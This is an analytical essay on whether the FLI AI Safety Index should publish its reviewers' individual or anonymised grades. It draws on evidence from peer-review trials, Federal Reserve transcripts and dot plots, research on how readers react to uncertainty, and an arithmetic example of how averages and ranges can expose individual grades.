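The bug affected other conferences too. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* warned that using or sharing the leaked identities would violate the conference's rules. The bug had very little effect on ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing system for language-technology conferences. The *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) explains that reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews, so pressure could have affected only a few late ones.

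ICLR had published anonymous scores for years, so the incident is evidence about failed anonymity, not about publishing scores in itself. But public scores made the leak worse, because anyone who obtained a reviewer's name could immediately connect it to a score and a review. FLI instead publishes its reviewers' names and keeps their grades confidential. If it published the grades under fixed codes, the only remaining secret would be which code belonged to which of the seven reviewers, and some readers might guess some of the matches from the reviewers' public statements.

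Timing would help FLI, as it helped ACL Rolling Review. If FLI released the codes and grades with the finished report, it would be too late to pressure a reviewer into changing a grade in that edition. Reviewers could still be pressured over the next edition, because most of the panel returns for it.

### Advisers and graders

FLI's task resembles grant review. In both, experts read a standard file, judge it against broad criteria and reduce mixed evidence to one mark. NIH and FLI both let reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit, but NIH asks the second and third reviewers to explain any difference in their weighting, while FLI only invites such explanations. The findings about severity, shared standards and weak agreement at the top of the range could therefore apply to company grades, although nobody has tested this.

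The main difference is that peer reviewers advise someone else, who considers the work after they finish. In its training for reviewers, NIH describes the first stage of its process as expert advice (NIH (2025)). NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process* describes a second stage, in which an advisory council considers how an application fits an institute's mission. At ICLR, the area chair must consider the reviews, the authors' response and the discussion, and ICLR says that scores "are not the only metric". If two reviewers give a paper an 8 and two give it a 2, the area chair can ask which pair understood the proof.

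FLI's staff do part of an editor's job by reading the forms and writing the findings, but as FLI describes the process, they don't reconsider a grade because the reviewers were divided. A journal can defend keeping disagreement from the public on the grounds that a responsible editor has already taken it into account. FLI can't make that argument because it has no such editor. Its readers, who include company staff, journalists and legislators, have to decide how much to rely on a grade, as an editor would, but they see only the average.

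A harsh reviewer also has a more lasting effect in the Index than in journal peer review. An author who gets an unusually severe referee can send the paper to another journal, where new people will read it, but a company is rated by mostly the same reviewers in the next edition of the Index.

FLI could run the NeurIPS experiment with less work than NeurIPS did, because it already has the evidence file and there are only nine companies. Seven additional experts could grade a single domain, such as Safety Frameworks, without seeing the first panel's results, and FLI could publish both panels' grades side by side. Both panels would almost certainly put Anthropic above Mistral, so comparing the overall rankings would be a weak test. It would be more useful to see how often a company's letter grade changed and whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their order.

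## How publishing dissent affects reviewers and readers

FLI keeps individual grades confidential because it expects reviewers to be more candid in private. A publisher may also fear that readers will stop trusting a panel once they see its members disagree. Nobody appears to have tested either effect on a scorecard of AI developers. The closest evidence comes from the committee that sets US interest rates, scientific journals, and experiments on how the public reacts to uncertain or disputed science.

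### The arguments on each side

The case for confidentiality rests on three claims about reviewers:

- Reviewers grade more honestly when nobody can trace a grade to them. Members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee disagreed aloud with their chairman less often after they learned that the public would be able to read transcripts of their meetings.
- A company can't put pressure on a reviewer over a grade it doesn't know about. The harassment and attempted bribery after the ICLR leak show that reviewers can face such pressure, though some of FLI's reviewers already criticise AI companies under their own names.
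- A private grade earns no applause. A reviewer known as a critic of the industry might grade more harshly if supporters could see the result. Economic theory predicts such posturing in some experts, but there is little direct evidence of it.

The case for disclosure also has three parts:

- An average without a spread looks more precise than it is, as with OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind.
- Reviewers prepare better when others can judge their work. At the Federal Reserve, newer committee members brought more figures to meetings after the change, as Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*.
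- Outsiders can spot a reviewer who is unusually harsh, lenient or careless. Researchers could measure the leniency of individual credit analysts because the agencies name them.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because those for confidentiality are all objections to linking grades to reviewers' names. Only one benefit of disclosure, holding individual reviewers accountable, requires names.

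### Why experts conform or posture when watched

Economists use the term "career concerns" for an expert's interest in looking competent to outsiders. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) gives a simple model of how this interest affects a committee. In the model, a competent member always reads the situation correctly, an incompetent member's view is worthless, and members don't know for certain which kind they are.

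Suppose there are two members, each with a 50% chance of being competent. Both are competent 25% of the time, and then they always agree. The rest of the time they agree only by luck, which happens in half of those cases. An outsider who learns whether they agreed should update as follows:

$$P(\text{competent}\mid\text{agree}) = \frac{0.25 + 0.125}{0.625} = 0.6, \qquad P(\text{competent}\mid\text{disagree}) = \frac{0.125}{0.375} \approx 0.33.$$

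Reviewers look more competent to outsiders when they agree than when they disagree, so they have a reason to hide their differences. *On committees of experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) concludes that this motive leads committees to present a united front. The motive should be strongest where outsiders can't check who was right, as with AI safety grades, because agreement is then their only evidence of the reviewers' competence.

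Other models predict the opposite. Experts who are unsure of their own ability tend to conform, while experts who know they are good have a reason to stand out and may exaggerate. Publishing their views strengthens whichever tendency they have. Several of FLI's reviewers are well-established professors, who might be more likely to exaggerate than to conform, but theory alone can't establish this, because it depends on how each of them sees their own standing.

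Secrecy can also distort how reviewers vote. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, considers committees whose individual votes are secret, so that outsiders judge every member by the group's decision. If a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often than they otherwise would, so a rule that already favors the status quo favors it even more. Publishing the votes removes this effect, but Levy also finds that a secret vote with the right voting rule may produce better decisions than a public one. The result doesn't transfer directly to FLI, whose reviewers don't vote and can't block a grade, but it is a reason not to assume that a grade is honest just because it is confidential.

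Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested a related model in a laboratory. Committees of two chose between two options, and changing the status quo required both votes. Able members knew the right answer, while less able members had only an unreliable hint. Members were rewarded for appearing able to an observer, not for choosing correctly.

A less able member can admit to being unsure and defer to a colleague when the discussion is secret, but nobody wants to admit uncertainty while an observer is watching. Changing one's mind also reveals a lack of ability, because an able member would never need to. Less able members who are being watched therefore stick to their first answer even when they think it is wrong.

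The size of the effect in the model depends on how many members are able and how good the hints are. Suppose that half are able and that the hints are right 70% of the time. The model then predicts these errors:

| | Secret discussion and votes | Public discussion and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision when the status quo is right | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Wrong decision when the change is right | 7.5% | 27.8% |
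| Average, if both are equally likely | 7.5% | 15% |

In the experiment, public committees made more wrong decisions than secret ones, as Fehrler and Hughes had predicted. They had also predicted that committees would do as well as secret ones if their votes were public but their discussion stayed private. Instead, the error rates of these committees were close to those of fully public ones. This suggests that publishing reviewers' grades under their names could do harm even if their comments stay confidential.

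But much of the damage comes from members failing to learn from each other. FLI's reviewers grade separately, so they have less of that learning to lose. A reviewer who has publicly given Meta a D might still hesitate to admit in the next edition, a year later, that a C would have been fairer.

### The Federal Reserve after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. When every seat is filled, 19 people take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote. When Alan Greenspan chaired the committee, from 1987 to 2006, he proposed a policy and the others then responded.

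Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. They later erased the tapes, as members believed, but kept typed transcripts. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication.

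In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage made this comparison for 1989 to 1997. They found that members were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal after the change, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Swank and colleagues counted the cases in the same data, leaving out 1993 and members who couldn't vote. (The figures for presidents are the totals minus the governors.)

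| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes counted | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Spoken disagreements with the chairman | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| by governors, who work in Washington | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| by presidents of regional Reserve Banks | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| Spoken disagreement, then a vote in favour | 27 | 16 | −41% |

Dissenting votes fell by more than spoken disagreement did, even though the Fed had published votes all along, so releasing transcripts shouldn't have changed them directly. Something other than the transcripts probably explains part of both declines, such as new members or an economy that was easier to agree about. Meade and Stasavage partly address this with a statistical model that takes economic conditions into account. In that model, the release of transcripts had no effect on votes but still reduced spoken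 disagreement.

Swank and colleagues suggest that members moved their arguments elsewhere. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would lead to private discussions before the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described such discussions among the governors, which the regional presidents didn't attend. His account fits the much larger fall among governors. But Meyer wasn't there before 1993, and several governors were replaced during the period, so this evidence doesn't prove that the arguments moved.

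If scorecard reviewers started comparing notes before submitting attributed grades, the published spread would shrink without any change in what they believed.

Hansen and colleagues used software to analyse the language of the transcripts. In the policy discussion, members asked 29.4% fewer questions after the change and made 15.7% fewer separate statements, but used 29.9% more words. The meetings became more scripted, although the Fed also began to edit transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. The average probability of dissent, predicted from the topics members discussed, didn't change significantly.

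A before-and-after comparison can't separate publicity from everything else that changed in 1993. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with those who had about 20 more years of experience at the Fed, because newcomers have more of a reputation to build. After the change, relative to the veterans, newcomers:

- cited about 48% more figures in the discussion of the economy, which members prepare in advance;
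- asked about 52% fewer questions in the discussion of policy;
- were about 3.5% more likely to avoid dissenting language there.

Newcomers thus seem to have prepared more and challenged others less. They also became more influential, in that colleagues, including Greenspan, were more likely to take up topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity. The evidence for conformity is also fairly fragile, because the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer significant when Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken dissent instead of the language-based measure.

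In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) modelled FOMC members' recommendations from 1970 to 2008. They also find that publicity reduced dissent, but estimate that it made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall. The main reason is that members who wanted to seem competent and unbiased suppressed their usual leanings towards higher or lower rates. Publicity worked better than secrecy in recessions but worse in booms.

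A fall in dissent can therefore mean that members hid useful information or that they stopped indulging a bias. The favourable estimate is less direct evidence than the counts of spoken disagreement, because it depends on using a model to infer which policy was right. Even so, showing that transparency reduces dissent isn't enough to show that it makes judgments worse.

The Fed is an imperfect comparison for FLI. Much of the conformity at the Fed consisted of members agreeing with a powerful chairman who had already stated his position. FLI's reviewers have no such proposal to agree with, though they can look up the previous edition's grades. Fed members also changed their behaviour despite the five-year delay in publication, so releasing reviewers' names a few years later may not solve the problem for FLI.

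Published votes may also understate disagreement. According to Meade's *The FOMC* (2005), as later corrected, voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote disagreed 19.3% of the time. Perhaps members dissented formally only when they disagreed strongly, or perhaps they wanted to support the chairman in public. A scorecard that asked reviewers to register a formal dissent would probably also miss milder disagreements.

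### Trials of signed and published reviews

In 1999, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues at the BMJ, a British medical journal, published a randomised trial called *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*. They sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and told one of them, chosen at random, that the authors would learn their name. Naming reviewers had no important effect on the quality of their reviews or on their recommendations, but 35% of those asked to be named declined to review, compared with 23% of the others.

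In a second BMJ trial, published in 2010, van Rooyen and colleagues told some reviewers that their signed reviews might appear on the journal's website. The comparison group's signed reviews went only to the authors. Across 471 papers, editors' ratings of review quality differed between the groups by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Reviewers told about possible publication spent an average of 25 minutes longer on their reviews. Of the reviewers the journal approached, 55% refused to take part.

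These results give little support to the fear that named reviewers write worse reviews, and more to the fear that fewer people will agree to review. A journal can ask someone else when a reviewer declines, but FLI has seven volunteers in a small field. The most hesitant experts might be those who depend on the companies for funding or access. If they left, the panel's average could change even if every remaining reviewer was candid.

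In a trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry, signed reviews were better and more courteous, but reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication (Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues, *Open peer review*, 2000). If reviewers were similarly lenient when their names appeared beside their grades, every company's score would rise. The BMJ trials found no such shift, so the size of the risk is unclear.

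Publishing reviews without names seems to do less harm than publishing them with names. In *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals*, Giangiacomo Bravo and colleagues (2019) studied a pilot at Elsevier journals that covered 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews. Publication had no significant effect on referees' willingness to review, their recommendations or how long they took. Referees could choose whether to sign, and only 8.1% did. The pilot wasn't a randomised trial, and one referee among thousands is harder to identify than one reviewer on a panel of seven, but it is the closest large-scale test of publishing anonymous judgments.

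### How readers react to uncertainty and to disputes

Experiments on readers give different answers depending on whether they show people an uncertain number or experts who disagree.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. People read about topics such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only an estimate, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly, and mostly in response to the verbal warnings.

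This favours printing a range beside a score over FLI's current practice of adding a sentence about how reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments.

Open disagreement seems to do more harm. In a US survey experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014, *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*) found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policy. They measured support for a policy, but not trust in the scientists. A reader who becomes less sure after learning that experts disagree may be responding sensibly.

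*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments. It found that disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects on audiences, while numerical error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none.

The spread of a panel's grades is a number, but it measures disagreement. Two reviewers might both say that a company deserves something between a D and a B, or one might say a D and the other a B. Both pairs of reports cover the same range, but in experiments by Michael Smithson, published in 1999 as *Conflict Aversion*, people preferred vague sources that agreed over precise sources that conflicted, and considered the agreeing sources more credible. Calling the spread a "margin of error" might therefore reduce trust less than printing a B beside a D. It would also be a little misleading,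 since the reviewers may disagree about what matters instead of making errors.

More recent work suggests that readers' views about experts change more easily than their views about policy. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told people how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Among 10,527 participants, estimates of that agreement became more accurate by about 0.47 standard deviations. Belief in climate change and worry about it moved by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and support for public action didn't directly change. Readers of a scorecard might likewise learn that a panel was divided without changing their opinion of Meta much.

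A publisher that wants to persuade people may have to choose between being trusted more and persuading more. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), John Kerr and colleagues gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties. Participants considered the two messages about Covid vaccines equally trustworthy. They trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly.

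FLI wants its Index to put pressure on companies and to be accepted as a fair assessment. On this evidence, disclosing disagreement might weaken the pressure somewhat but make the Index more credible, especially to sceptics. In Kerr's experiments, people with neutral or negative views of the subject consistently found the balanced messages more trustworthy. The most important sceptical readers of the Index are perhaps company staff and legislators who doubt FLI's motives, but no experiment has tested these groups.

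### Whether recorded dissent can strengthen a consensus

Beatty and Moore (2010) argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* that a group of experts can be more credible when it admits that some of its members disagree. If the public trusts only unanimous experts, the experts have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts and to press holdouts to give in. Outsiders then can't tell whether everyone was convinced or some members just stopped arguing, so unanimity loses much of its value as evidence. When a competent minority still openly disagrees, outsiders can see that the majority's view has faced serious criticism.

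Under a proposed standard called "deliberative acceptance", members of a group agree, after a proper discussion, to let a conclusion stand as the group's position, even if some of them personally reject it. Those who reject it vouch only for the process that produced it. The group also reports how many members still disagree and why.

This argument is about what readers have reason to trust. Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment suggests that many readers react differently, but it doesn't refute the argument, because participants had no evidence that the dissenters considered the process fair. Giving them that evidence might change their reaction, but nobody appears to have tested this directly.

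Another worry is that interested parties will exploit dissent. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* acknowledges that industries and think tanks have funded dissenting research to create doubt and delay regulation, but argues that targeting dissent itself is a misguided and dangerous response. FLI is less exposed to manufactured dissent than a scientific field is, because it chooses its own reviewers. If a company quoted the one reviewer who liked its safety framework, FLI could respond by publishing the other six grades.

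FLI's current process wouldn't meet Beatty and Moore's standard even if it published every grade, because its reviewers don't deliberate. A reviewer who gave Google DeepMind an F without reading the arguments for a C hasn't had a chance to be persuaded by them. FLI could send the other reviewers' anonymised grades and reasons to any reviewer whose grade is more than a letter away from the rest, ask whether they want to keep it, and publish a short explanation if they do. It should report the first grades as well as the final ones, as in a Delphi study.

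### Showing spread without names

The Federal Reserve has published anonymous individual judgments since 2012. Four times a year, each participant in its rate-setting committee submits the interest rate they think would be appropriate at the end of that year and each of the next few, and the Fed publishes each answer as an unlabelled dot. This "dot plot" can show disagreement that doesn't appear in the votes. In June 2023, the committee voted unanimously to leave the rate at 5–5.25%, but the dots for the end of that year ranged from about 5.1% to 6.1%. Some of that spread came from participants who had no vote and from different forecasts for the economy.

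The dots in the Fed's dot plot aren't labeled with participant codes, so readers can't match a participant's rate projection for this year with the same person's rate projection for next year or inflation forecast. Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, has argued for publishing the projections in an anonymous table that groups each participant's answers together. FLI would also have to choose between shuffling the grades and giving each reviewer a fixed code.

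Anonymity protects reviewers least when their views are outliers. In September 2025, one dot on the Federal Reserve's chart of anonymous interest rate projections for the end of the year was far below the others. Observers assumed it belonged to Stephen Miran, who had just joined the board and was the only member to vote for a larger cut at that meeting, and he confirmed it. An AI safety expert who has publicly called a company's plans worthless would be just as easy to match with a lone F.

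A panel can also report disagreement without publishing individual judgments. Medical researchers use the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method to decide when a treatment is suitable. A panel, typically of nine experts, rates each use of the treatment from 1 to 9. Members rate privately, discuss the results, and rate again. A median of 7 to 9 normally means "appropriate". But if at least three of the nine members rate a use from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9, the panel is in disagreement and the result is "uncertain", whatever the median.

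Suppose nine members rate a treatment 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median of 7 would be enough on its own for the treatment to pass, but the method classifies it as uncertain because three members rated it 3 or lower and five rated it 7 or higher. Disagreement changes the published result here, while in the AI Safety Index it only changes the average.

FLI can't copy the thresholds unchanged, because nearly all the grades in Existential Safety are probably low. A panel split between Fs and Cs would never trigger a rule that required three high grades. With seven graders, FLI could instead compare the third-lowest grade with the third-highest and print "panel divided" if they are at least one full letter apart. The panel with two camps in the opening section would get this label, since those grades are a D and a B. The panel with one outlier wouldn't, since they are a C and a C+. The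 rule is designed to ignore the two lowest and two highest grades, so it protects outliers but doesn't report them.

### How an average and a range can reveal three grades

These formats protect reviewers only if enough people graded the domain. Suppose a panel has seven reviewers whose names are public, but only three of them graded Existential Safety. They gave a company an F, a D and a B-, which are worth 0, 1.0 and 2.7. The publisher reports an average of 1.23 and a range of 2.7, and withholds the individual grades.

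On FLI's scale, only three pairs of grades are 2.7 points apart: F and B-, D and A-, and D+ and A. The average of 1.23 means the three grades total 3.7. If the lowest were a D and the highest an A-, the total would be at least 5.7, and with a D+ and an A it would be even higher. The lowest and highest grades must therefore be an F and a B-, and the remaining grade is $3.7 - 0 - 2.7 = 1.0$, a D.

This example isn't unusual. There are 455 possible combinations of three letter grades, ignoring their order. An average to two decimals and an exact range identify the combination in 413 of them, and leave only two candidates in the other 42. Less precise reporting helps, but by very different amounts:

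| What the publisher prints | Combinations that fit |
|---|---|
| D | 26 |
| D, with grades "more than two letters apart" | 9 |
| Average of 1.23 | 8 |
| D, with a range of 2.7 | 2 |
| Average of 1.23, with a range of 2.7 | 1 |

Replacing the average with a letter does little to hide individual grades if the range stays exact, because the range still reveals the F and the B-. Publishing a standard deviation to two decimals beside the average would also reveal all three grades. Reporting the range as a broad band leaves nine possible combinations, with the highest grade anywhere from a C+ to an A-. But the lowest grade is an F in all nine, so readers would still learn that a reviewer had failed the company.

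To learn who gave which grade, a reader has to match the three letters to names. There are $7 \times 6 \times 5 = 210$ ways to do this if the reader doesn't know which three of the seven reviewers graded the domain. If the reviewers' expertise makes the three obvious, there are only six, and one public remark about the company could reduce them to two. Graders can infer more because they know their own grade. The one who gave the D can subtract it from the total and see that the other two grades add up to 2.7, which leaves three possible pairs even without the range.

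The safest remedy is to have more graders. With seven, five grades lie between the highest and lowest, so many combinations of grades usually fit the published average and range. The range can still expose an outlier, so the interquartile range or the "panel divided" label would be safer. For domains with only three or four graders, the publisher could pool results across domains, for example by reporting that reviewers were more than two letters apart in two of a company's six domains, without naming the two.

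If a reviewer keeps the same code throughout the Index, anyone who works out who gave one grade can identify up to 54 of that reviewer's grades. FLI could instead give each reviewer a new code in each domain and keep it for all nine companies. Readers could then check whether a reviewer was harsh throughout a domain, and one correct guess would expose at most nine grades. Readers couldn't check for a halo effect across domains, but FLI could calculate that itself and publish the result.

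When reviewers on a small panel can choose whether to sign their grades, each person's choice affects the others' anonymity. If five of seven reviewers sign and the publisher also prints the two unsigned grades, only two people could have given them. A publisher that offers signatures would therefore need the consent of the reviewers who prefer to stay anonymous, or would have to withhold the unsigned grades until more of the panel agreed to sign.
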